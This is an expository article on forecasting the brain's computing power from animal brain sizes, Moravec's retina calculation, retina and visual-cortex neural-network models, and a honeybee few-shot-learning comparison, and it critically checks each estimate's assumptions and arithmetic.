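A list of behaviours is a crude measure of ability, though, because it shows that an animal hunts but not how far away it can spot its prey. Changizi accepts that larger brains can provide finer resolution, higher sensitivity and greater precision. Software also needs more computing for these improvements. Processing a sharper image, for example, takes more arithmetic even if the program does nothing new with it. Brain size could therefore be a reasonable guide to computing power even if it doesn't track intelligence well.

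### What critics of neuron counts say

Counting cortical neurons doesn't remove the effect of body size. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90% among primates. They were responding to a dispute over Herculano-Houzel's proposal, based on an estimated neuron count, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had primate-like abilities. They accept that neuron counts correlate with some abilities, but consider the relationship too noisy to predict what a particular species can do. They had used the high neuron counts for whales as evidence against Herculano-Houzel in an earlier paper, but withdrew that argument after the minke whale study.

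Their more basic complaint is that hardly anyone has tested the correlation properly. They know of only one study that used neuron counts and accounted for the resemblance between related species. It found that birds with more neurons in the pallium invent new ways of feeding more often, but it also linked innovation to relative measures of brain size. Results from comparisons within a species are mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains provide some support for the idea that more neurons improve cognition, laboratory mice don't, and the evidence in humans is moderate and differs between the sexes.

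The evidence from primates, the best-studied group, isn't much clearer. A 2007 analysis found that absolute brain size predicted their performance on cognitive tests better than EQ did. But *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* notes that body size seemed to predict it better still, though greater weight is not a plausible cause of intelligence. The paper also describes the test data as neither accurate nor comprehensive. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that mouse lemurs did as well as monkeys on a set of primate intelligence tests, despite having brains 1/200th the size.

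Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that there is a single ability for brain size to correlate with. They compare the debate to arguing about whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders is the better measure of how it works, when engines serve different purposes. Performance on a test also depends on an animal's body. In one experiment, three species of monkey watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and their responses depended on whether they had opposable thumbs. This objection is less damaging to a forecast about reproducing one well-defined function than to one that places a whole AI system on a scale of animal intelligence.

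### From species to parts of one brain

The exponent *a* in the scaling formula determines how fast computing needs grow with tissue. Animal data can help set it when the reference and the target are whole brains measured by mass. If a brain's computing is proportional to its number of neurons, the scaling rules make *a* about 0.77 for non-primate mammals and 0.88 for primates. A thousandfold increase in brain mass then raises the computing estimate about 210-fold for non-primate mammals and 450-fold for primates. If the larger neurons of big brains have more synapses and each does more computing, *a* is closer to 1.

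Rankings of intelligence can't determine the exponent relating ability to brain size, because they put species in order without measuring how far apart they are. Alexander concluded from the bird evidence that the abilities of animal-like AI might grow roughly in proportion to computing power. That conclusion requires a scale for measuring how many times as capable a chimpanzee is as a baboon, and nobody has one.

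The number of cortical neurons is the most defensible measure for comparing species, although it is noisy. Brain mass is a very poor guide when comparing primates with other mammals, and the total number of neurons is a poor guide when a species has an unusual cerebellum. But the success of cortical neuron counts is a problem for estimates that scale up from one part of a brain to another, because these counts exclude the cerebellum, where most human neurons are. If neurons were interchangeable between regions, elephants should rank above humans in ability, because they have more neurons in total.

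Comparing cortices between species works, to the extent that it does, because they perform a similar range of jobs with similar types of cell. The retina differs from the cortex in both respects. A correlation between species also can't show that the cortex produces the ability by itself. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, so ranking them by cortical neurons gives much the same order as ranking them by total neurons. The case for ignoring the cerebellum therefore depends mainly on data from one elephant and one whale. Barton and Barrett point out that connected brain regions tend to evolve together, and that in apes the cerebellum grew faster than the neocortex.

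## Scaling up from the retina

Forecasters often start from the retina, even though it differs from the rest of the brain, because it is one of the few parts of the nervous system whose function engineers can describe well enough to program. The best-known example is Moravec's calculation, which he revised several times and Carlsmith later redid with much more detailed models of the retina.

### A billion instructions a second

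The retina's light-sensitive cells turn an image into electrical signals. Bipolar cells carry the signals onward, while horizontal and amacrine cells spread them sideways. Ganglion cells then send the result down the optic nerve as spikes. Each ganglion cell responds to one patch of the image. Many compare the brightness at the centre of their patch with that around it, so they respond strongly to an edge and weakly to a blank wall. Others respond to changes over time, which indicate movement.

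Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, converted this work into computer instructions in four steps:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, one from each ganglion cell, so the retina makes about a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program uses about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
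4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec chose the retina because scientists understood its structure well and could study it in living animals, and because roboticists had already written programs that did similar work.

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his own experience with robot vision, and Carlsmith reports that the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected it to be accurate. The figure of ten images a second is easier to question. People stop seeing separate images at about that rate, but Moravec acknowledged that they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Ralph Merkle made a similar estimate in *Brain limits*. He allowed 100 additions per detection and 100 detections a second, which gave him 10¹⁰ operations a second for the retina, ten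 times Moravec's figure.

Setting *q* to 1 in the fourth step means assuming that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec wrote in *ripples and puddles* that most of the brain remained mysterious, but that its neurons seemed to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

### How many times larger the brain is

Moravec didn't always use a factor of 100,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his first estimate, in the early 1970s, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and gave 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. *The Universal Robot* expresses this estimate as one Cray 2 supercomputer for the retina and ten thousand for the brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger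 than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

The middle figure, 10¹³, is puzzling because it doesn't follow from Moravec's 1998 neuron counts. He gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹². Getting 10¹³ takes a ratio of 10,000. He may have compromised between the 1,000 he got from neurons and the 100,000 he got from volume. In a remark Carlsmith quotes from the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec says the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, which would be a reason to adjust a neuron count upwards. Or Moravec may have assumed that the brain has a trillion neurons, the top of the range Merkle used.

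The volume ratio of 100,000 has a bigger problem. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At that size, its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain is at least 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, a retina of that thickness would have to be about 5.5 mm on each side.

Carlsmith cites much larger dimensions from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who put the retina's area at 2,500 square millimetres and its thickness at 0.16 mm. Those figures give it a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, so the brain is only about 3,750 times as large. But Sarpeshkar's area looks too big. A human eyeball is about 24 mm across, so its surface is only about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina doesn't line all of it. With an area of 1,000 square millimetres and the same thickness, the brain is about 9,400 times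 as large as the retina. A realistic ratio is therefore between 4,000 and 10,000, which lowers Moravec's estimate for the brain from 10¹⁴ to between 4 × 10¹² and 10¹³.

The smaller retina is partly defensible. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which contains another version of the calculation, describes the edge and motion circuitry as a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, and mentions the light detectors separately. Leaving out the light detectors is reasonable, because a vision program starts with a camera image. The patch has a volume of about 0.03 cubic centimetres, which gives a ratio of nearly 50,000. But it covers only about 300 square millimetres. If the same thin layer covered 1,000 square millimetres, the ratio would be 15,000.

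Carlsmith compared several other ways of measuring size. The last column multiplies each ratio by Moravec's billion operations a second for the retina.

| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

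The range for the neuron ratio depends mainly on whether the retina's light detectors, about 100 million of them, are included. Without them the retina has only tens of millions of neurons. Either way, the ratio mostly compares the retina with the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from its weight, so an error in the retina's size would affect both the energy ratio and the lower volume ratio, and the first is not independent support for the second. The synapse ratio depends on a count of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith couldn't tell where that number came from.

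In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that the retina and the cortex are built too differently to compare by volume, as Moravec had done. The retina has to be a thin sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do significantly more computing. Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, and thought the brain had 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small. But his ratio is smaller than Moravec's volume ratio, which lowers the estimate, so his numbers make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

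Moravec replied that two small neurons take the same energy and materials as one that is twice as large, so he expected evolution to maximise the computing done per unit of volume, whatever the size of the cells. In the AI Impacts survey, the monkeys had no overall advantage over parrots with smaller brains, which gives some reason to doubt this. Moravec also suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. But that supports counting synapses more than measuring volume, and counting synapses gives a higher estimate than the one he published.

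He agreed that the retina is unusual and said he would have used another structure if he had found a convincing computational match for one. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue. In that case his estimate is too high. But evolution may also have found better designs for tissue that doesn't have to be transparent, which would make the estimate too low.

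### Checking the result against chess

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The two players were about equally strong, as the estimate would predict if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

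Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec considered 1/30 plausible for Kasparov "but hardly anyone else". If he had estimated the brain at a billion MIPS, the efficiency would have had to be 1/300, which sounds just as plausible. His figures also show that such efficiencies can vary widely. He rated human ability at general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which makes the brain's efficiency at arithmetic less than one part in 10¹⁴.

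Deep Blue also played chess very differently from Kasparov. Moravec attributed the progress of chess machines especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. A human considers very few, so the amount of computing one method needs doesn't tell us how much the other uses. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS came from special-purpose chips, and Moravec (1998) put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*.

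With a more realistic retina volume, his method puts the brain at about 4 to 10 million MIPS, and Deep Blue would have had between a third and three-quarters of that. Kasparov is very unlikely to have applied that much of his brain's computing power effectively to chess. So either the lower estimate is wrong or Deep Blue used far more computing than Kasparov did, and we can't tell which from the match.

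Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes. Computers typically have about one megabyte per MIPS, so this again suggests 100 million MIPS. But that ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient. Moravec noted that audio and video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte, and automated data libraries have far fewer.

### What else the retina does

The retina does a lot more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith lists several examples. The retina partly compensates for its own delay by anticipating where a moving object will be. When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells signal that the next flash is missing. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and helps suppress the blur when the eyes jump between points.

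Moravec's estimate of a billion instructions a second doesn't cover all this, so it may be too low to replicate the retina. To find out how much computing it takes to do everything the retina does, some neuroscientists train artificial neural networks to predict ganglion cells' spikes in response to natural scenes. A program that could do this for every ganglion cell under all conditions would reproduce everything the retina sends to the brain.

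### Networks that predict the retina's output

Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, helped develop one of these networks. The salamander cells it models may behave differently from human ones. It takes a patch of video 50 pixels wide and 50 high, divided into steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each step it uses the latest 40 frames to predict how fast a ganglion cell is firing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) breaks down the cost of each step:

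| Layer of the network | Units | FLOP per unit | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 10,368 | 18,001 | 187 million |
| Layer 2 | 5,408 | 1,937 | 10.5 million |
| Layer 3 | 1 per ganglion cell | 10,816 | 10,816 |

At 100 steps per second, predicting one ganglion cell takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, twenty times Moravec's estimate for the entire retina. But the first two layers account for nearly all of that, and many cells can share them. Each additional cell adds only 10,816 FLOP per step. Baccus can easily imagine the same network predicting 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel, for a total of 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or about 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells.

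Carlsmith uses this figure but says he isn't sure how many cells should share a network, a choice that greatly affects the estimate. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells. If ten cells shared each network, the retina would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Baccus's other comments make the lower number more believable. He thinks a full model would need roughly one simple unit per cell, or perhaps one for every two or three cells. The retina has around 10 million cells besides its light detectors. If each needs a unit that takes as much computation as those in the network's first two layers, the full model would need between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

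Carlsmith also considers a network that Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells and published in 2017. It uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Several cells can share this network too, but Carlsmith is unsure how much more computation it would need for more cells, so he counts a whole network for each cell. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, which probably overstates the computation this design needs.

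Both networks predict the cells they were tested on fairly well. For Baccus's model, the correlation between its predictions and a cell's responses is about 85–90% of the correlation between the cell's own responses to repeated showings of the same video. But a high average can hide a serious failure. Baccus points out that a model that misses a tiger in the bushes might lose only a tiny fraction of its score.

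The models also leave out some of what a working retina does. When Open Philanthropy interviewed Baccus, his group had not checked whether the model reproduced how cells fire together, which most people in the field think carries information. The group also had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim. But Baccus thought that complete models for natural scenes were in sight and that a fairly small type of network would probably be enough.

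E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*, he said neuroscientists are "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, though the end may be in sight. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell that do very different things, and the code may differ between individual retinas. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even that might not be enough data.

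The retina, the usual reference region, doesn't quite meet the method's main requirement, which is that software already matches the region's function. Researchers are held back mostly by a lack of data and understanding. Chichilnisky thinks replicating the brain is hard because it is difficult to work out how to organise the software, not because of the hardware.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

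Moravec allowed 1,000 operations a second for each ganglion cell, while Baccus's network uses about 10⁷ and Batty's about 10⁸. Part of the gap comes from time resolution. Moravec's program produces an output ten times a second, Baccus's network 100 times, and Batty's about 1,200 times, which accounts for a factor of 10 for Baccus's network and 120 for Batty's. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from the number of operations per output, since Moravec allowed 100 for each cell and both networks use roughly 100,000.

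Moravec's program needs to find the edges and movements in an image, and its results can differ from a ganglion cell's output as long as they are equally useful. The networks have to predict each cell's firing, including quirks that may make no difference to what a person sees. Useful vision could therefore require much less computing than spike prediction, but much more than edge detection, which omits some of the retina's functions.

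Carlsmith doubts that the missing functions can explain the whole gap. If Moravec's estimates of the computation needed to detect edges and movement are right, he would be surprised if the retina's other work multiplied them by 10,000 or 100,000. He also compares Baccus's network with an image classifier. The classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run ten times a second, half as much as the network, although its colour images have 20 times as many pixels. It presumably does some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, before it recognises objects.

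The networks may also be larger than necessary. Researchers chose their size and design to get good predictions, without establishing how small they could be. Baccus expects that his network could be simpler if it included some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms. Chichilnisky compares this to approximating a cosine by adding up a large number of polynomial terms, when it is much simpler to use the cosine itself. A network may need many operations to approximate a mechanism that isn't built into it, while a program based on the right formula could need only a few.

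### From 10¹³ for the retina to 10²⁰ for the brain

Carlsmith multiplied the network figures of 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by the same size ratios he had applied to Moravec's figure. This gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, compared with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ from Moravec's figure. He regards the higher range as weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s he got by counting neuron and synapse operations. He isn't sure how these networks would scale to a whole retina, and they may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

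The top of Carlsmith's range, 10²⁰, is especially doubtful. It requires giving every ganglion cell its own copy of Batty's network and then multiplying by the highest synapse ratio, which depends on the retinal synapse count that he couldn't trace.

One good reason to scale by synapses is that the arithmetic in an artificial network grows with its number of connections. But many neurons in early sensory systems release their chemical signals continuously, whereas a typical synapse elsewhere in the brain receives a spike about once a second or less. A synapse in the retina may therefore do more computing than an average one, in which case scaling by synapses gives too high an estimate. With the lower network figure and a volume ratio of 4,000 to 10,000, the estimate for the whole brain is 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is still within the range Carlsmith got from neurons and synapses.

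Even a perfect model of the retina would leave the value of *q* uncertain. Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether modelling a cortical neuron would take about as much computing as modelling a retinal one, though he thought a comparison by volume might work. He also described two differences that could make cortical neurons take more computing to model. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than a retinal one. The cortex also has much more feedback than the retina, which might make the exact timing of spikes important, so a model might have to work in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10. If each step took the same amount of computing, the shorter steps would multiply the total by ten.

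Chichilnisky considers the retina a reasonable default guide to the rest of the brain. In his experience, neuroscientists discover something in the retina and then find it in the brain 20 to 40 years later. For example, retina researchers recognised the importance of different cell types decades ago, and cortex researchers did so much more recently. The brain is probably better than the retina at changing with experience, but he expects the difference to be one of degree. He also sees no reason to think that some types of neuron are radically simple and others radically complicated.

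## Scaling up from the visual cortex and from small animals

No software does everything a retina does, but by the mid-2010s artificial neural networks could label photographs about as accurately as people can. People rely on the visual cortex for this task, so forecasters had a second brain region to compare with software. The visual cortex is also more typical of the brain than the retina is, because its tissue resembles the rest of the cortex.

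The networks resemble the visual cortex in ways nobody designed. Carlsmith notes that units in their early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, much as neurons in V1 do. Researchers can use the activity inside a network to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex will respond to a picture. They have also used networks to design pictures that make neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, fire faster than any natural image does. So the networks and the cortex plausibly do some of the same work, but it is hard to say how much.

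### Carlsmith's estimate, step by step

Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per picture, it includes the right answer about 95% of the time, and so did a person who took the same test. He then reasons as follows:

1. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
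2. People are better than the program in several ways, so he multiplies its cost by 10, 100 or 1,000.
3. The visual cortex has somewhere between 1 and 10 billion neurons, or 1–10% of the brain's total.
4. Labelling pictures is only part of what the visual cortex does. He tries shares of 10%, 1% and 0.3%, the last of which equals 1% of V1.
5. Multiplying the shares from steps 3 and 4 gives the fraction of the brain that the program matches. Dividing the program's adjusted cost by that fraction gives the cost of the whole brain.

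| Estimate | Cost multiplier | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The overall range is almost the same as the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s he got by counting neuron and synapse operations. This agreement is unimpressive because he didn't measure the multipliers and shares, which he calls "very made-up".

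The program takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres, which suggests a multiplier of roughly 10. The multiplier of 100 is the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a larger model that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Earlier programs had lost 40–45% of their performance on ObjectNet, a set of pictures designed to be less predictable than the usual test. The multiplier of 1,000 is a guess, and Carlsmith doesn't regard it as an upper limit.

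The size of the visual cortex is easier to estimate. In Van Essen's map, vision takes up 27% of the cortical surface. At average density, that area contains about 4.3 billion neurons, or 5% of the brain's total. Scaling by neuron count changes the middle estimate to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scaling by mass instead lowers it to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because the visual cortex has a larger share of the brain's mass than of its neurons.

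The share of the visual cortex devoted to labelling pictures is the weakest number in the calculation. Carlsmith looked for evidence in recordings from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys. In about half of the neurons, the picture shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing, and the average for that half was 28%. Networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of this explained variation. Multiplying the three fractions gives 7%, which is seven times the share of V1 that his high estimate assumes.

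The share of V1's firing that a network predicts doesn't measure how much of V1's work the network does. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. Nobody knows how much computation those signals involve, or whether V1 needs them to identify objects.

Carlsmith worries most that the question may not have an answer. He compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" No measurement of a horse could show whether even a cautious-sounding answer, such as "at least a millionth", was right.

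The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much computing per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle estimate, with everything else unchanged, gives 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Locating objects presumably accounts for more of the visual cortex's work than labelling does, which would lower this figure by an unknown amount.

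It is also unclear what counts as human performance. People know roughly 5,000 faces and perhaps as many as 30,000 kinds of object, far more than the program's 1,000 categories. But networks beat people by more than five percentage points at identifying ordinary pictures shown for a fifth of a second.

Carlsmith argues that to get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, you have to assume that matching even 1% of V1 takes about 1,000 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2 uses. He takes this as weak evidence that his estimate from neurons and synapses isn't much too low.

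He also lists three estimates based on other abilities, though he didn't check them:

| Source | Ability | Software, operations per second | Assumed share of brain | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler, 2019 | Recognising speech | 10⁹ | more than 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Eric Drexler, 2019 | Translating a sentence each second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Locating sounds | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |

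If the method worked well, different abilities would give similar figures for the same brain. The actual figures differ by a factor of 100, which is less than the spread in Carlsmith's estimates from vision alone.

### The same region with a costlier program

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes a simpler calculation. It compares all of V1, which has 280 million neurons, to CoAtNet-7, one of the best image classifiers at the time. CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per picture, or 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The brain has about 307 times as many neurons as V1, so the estimate for the whole brain is 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

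The LessWrong estimate falls inside Carlsmith's middle range, but mostly by coincidence. Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2 and raised the estimate by assuming that the program needed improvement and did only a small fraction of the cortex's work. The LessWrong calculation starts with CoAtNet-7, which uses 2,600 times as much computation per picture, and assumes that it does everything V1 does. With EfficientNet-B2 instead, the same calculation gives only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

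By the post's own account, its main assumption fails because no program did everything the region does. People also combine the blurred fragments from successive eye movements, build something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and track how it changes. Some of this may happen outside V1, which was one reason for leaving out the other visual areas.

CoAtNet-7 and V1 take in similar amounts of data per image, so one of the listed gaps is smaller than it looks. The post compares the eye's 120 million rods, which detect dim light, with the quarter of a million pixels in CoAtNet-7's input. But V1 receives only what the optic nerve's million fibres carry, and a quarter of a million pixels with three colour values each comes to nearly 800,000 numbers.

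### Parameters per neuron

Some people compare software with brain regions by size instead of by amount of computation. The blog post *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs* divides the parameter counts of three programs by the neuron counts of three brain regions. Parakeet turns speech into text, Kokoro turns text into speech, and SAM2 picks out objects in images. The ratios range from 0.8 to 6 parameters per neuron.

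The post applies these ratios to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and reasoning, which it says has 1.3 billion neurons. The ratios predict that a reasoning program needs between 1.04 and 7.8 billion parameters. Language models with 12–14 billion parameters were doing well when the post was written. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion, scored 84.8% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with about 89.8% for human experts. The post calls this a "stunning alignment", but its summary gives the upper end of the predicted range as 13 billion, while its own ratios give 7.8 billion.

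The match depends on which regions the post chose. Its figure of 140 million neurons for V1 covers only one hemisphere, according to the source that Carlsmith quotes, so the ratio for vision should be 0.8 instead of 1.6. There is also a good case for using larger regions, because SAM2 outlines whole objects, which is more than V1 does by itself, and Parakeet recognises words, which takes more than the first auditory area. In the table below, the figures for the larger regions are based on the shares of cortex given earlier and assume average neuron density.

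| Program | Parameters | Region in the post | Parameters per neuron | Larger region | Parameters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 600 million | Primary auditory cortex, 100 million neurons | 6 | All hearing areas, 1.3 billion | 0.5 |
| Kokoro | 82 million | Broca's area, 100 million | 0.8 | Language network, 560 million | 0.15 |
| SAM2 | 224 million | V1, 140 million | 1.6 | All visual areas, 4.3 billion | 0.05 |

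Using the larger regions lowers the prediction for the prefrontal cortex to between 70 million and 600 million parameters. But reasoning may use much more than the prefrontal cortex. The half of the cortex that Van Essen left for thought, emotion and language has about 8 billion neurons, and the post's original ratios predict 7 to 49 billion parameters for that half. Defensible answers therefore range from about 70 million to 49 billion parameters, a factor of 700.

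Changing the software has a similar effect. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5 billion parameters, or 9 for each neuron in V1, which would predict almost 12 billion parameters for the prefrontal cortex. This estimate is closer to the 12–14 billion the post tried to explain, but only because it uses a much larger vision program for the same region. Programs with 12–14 billion parameters are also popular partly because they fit on a home graphics card, a reason unrelated to the prefrontal cortex.

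A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, and a cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses. At 1.6 parameters per neuron, there are more than 4,000 synapses for every parameter. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to the compute needed to run a vision network, because the network applies the same parameters at many places in an image. CoAtNet-7, for example, performs about 1,000 operations per parameter for each image.

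### Honeybees and few-shot learning

Using small animals avoids some of these problems. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, so a forecaster can compare software with a large part of the brain instead of a small patch of cortex. In 2020 an intern at Open Philanthropy made this comparison for few-shot image classification, learning to recognise a category from a few examples.

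The bee results came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture, and chose among four pictures, one of which marked the way to sugar water. The bees spent three days learning to pick the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then tested whether the bees would pick a different picture of the same kind, such as another landscape or another star-shaped flower. The bees did so about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

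The intern compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. The network chose correctly among five categories 72.8% of the time after one example of each. The intern estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options. The network's pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the bees probably saw the pictures in the maze at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

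The network uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, the intern used Carlsmith's figures for human neurons and synapses to estimate that the whole brain does about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, which the intern took to be the main site of learning and visual processing, make up about a third of the brain, so the relevant part does about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. At five seconds per decision, the bee uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or about 1,000 times as much as the network uses per picture.

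The five seconds are a guess, since the experimenters didn't report how long a decision took. If a bee can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second, as people can, the gap shrinks from 1,000-fold to 20-fold. The comparison also counts all the bee's computation in the maze, where it looked at a sample and four alternatives, but only the network's computation for a single picture. If the network has to process all five pictures, the original gap shrinks to 200-fold.

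The intern warned that the comparison was biased against bees. Engineers had built the network for this task, whereas the bees had trained only to find identical pictures and still generalised. Bees also do many other things with the same brain, and they seem to learn new tasks from far fewer examples than networks need.

A reader who summarised the work for an AI safety newsletter added that a bee may know the right answer but fly somewhere else, so a bee that recognised the category 90% of the time could still land correctly only 60% of the time. He guessed that a program able to do a broad range of valuable work would need about a twentieth of the brain's computing power, rather than a thousandth.

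The bee study is still a better test than the cortex comparisons, because it starts with a prediction. Carlsmith's figures per neuron and synapse imply a computing budget for the bee, and the network performs one of the bee's tasks well within it. That supports the idea that such budgets are large enough for individual tasks, but a program that did everything a bee does might use most of the budget or exceed it.

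### Predicting the neurons of the visual cortex

Researchers have also trained networks to predict the firing of cortical neurons, as others did for the retina. If these networks reproduced the activity of a whole region, forecasters would no longer have to guess what share of the region's work a classifier does. Recent results suggest that performing a region's task and reproducing its activity are quite different goals.

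For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks of different sizes to recognise objects and compared them with the brains and behaviour of primates. As training compute rose, the networks' pattern of mistakes became steadily more like that of primates, with the fitted curve approaching a perfect score of 1, but the score for predicting neural activity levelled off at about 0.48.

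Even behaviour improves slowly. On the fitted curve, halving the remaining difference takes about 100,000 times as much training compute. A forecaster doesn't need to include that compute in an estimate, because a program can recognise objects as well as a person while making different mistakes. But the results are a reason not to treat a good classifier as a replacement for the tissue.

The prediction models seem to need data more than computing power. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. Its predictions kept improving with more data, while the benefit of larger networks levelled off. Much more data might make larger networks useful again, so the size of today's models is weak evidence of how large a complete model of the tissue would need to be.

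A model can also predict the activity of neurons well without working the way they do. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines a leading model of the mouse visual cortex and finds that it processes images differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". For replicating a function, this difference matters only if the model's predictions fail on images unlike its training data.

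The clearest evidence on how large a network needs to be comes from *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026). They built a network with 60 million parameters to predict the activity of neurons in macaque V4, then produced models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and similar accuracy. In an earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), the large network explained 60% of the predictable variation in firing and the small models explained 55%. ResNet-50, a standard object-recognition network with about 500 times as many parameters as a small model, explained 45%.

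A whole-brain estimate based on the large network would therefore far overstate what is needed to predict any one neuron. It is less clear how much smaller a model of an entire region could be. Each small model has about 12,000 parameters and predicts one neuron, whereas the large network can predict many. Separate small models for 5,000 neurons would together have as many parameters as the large network. But their early stages are similar, so they could probably share parameters too.

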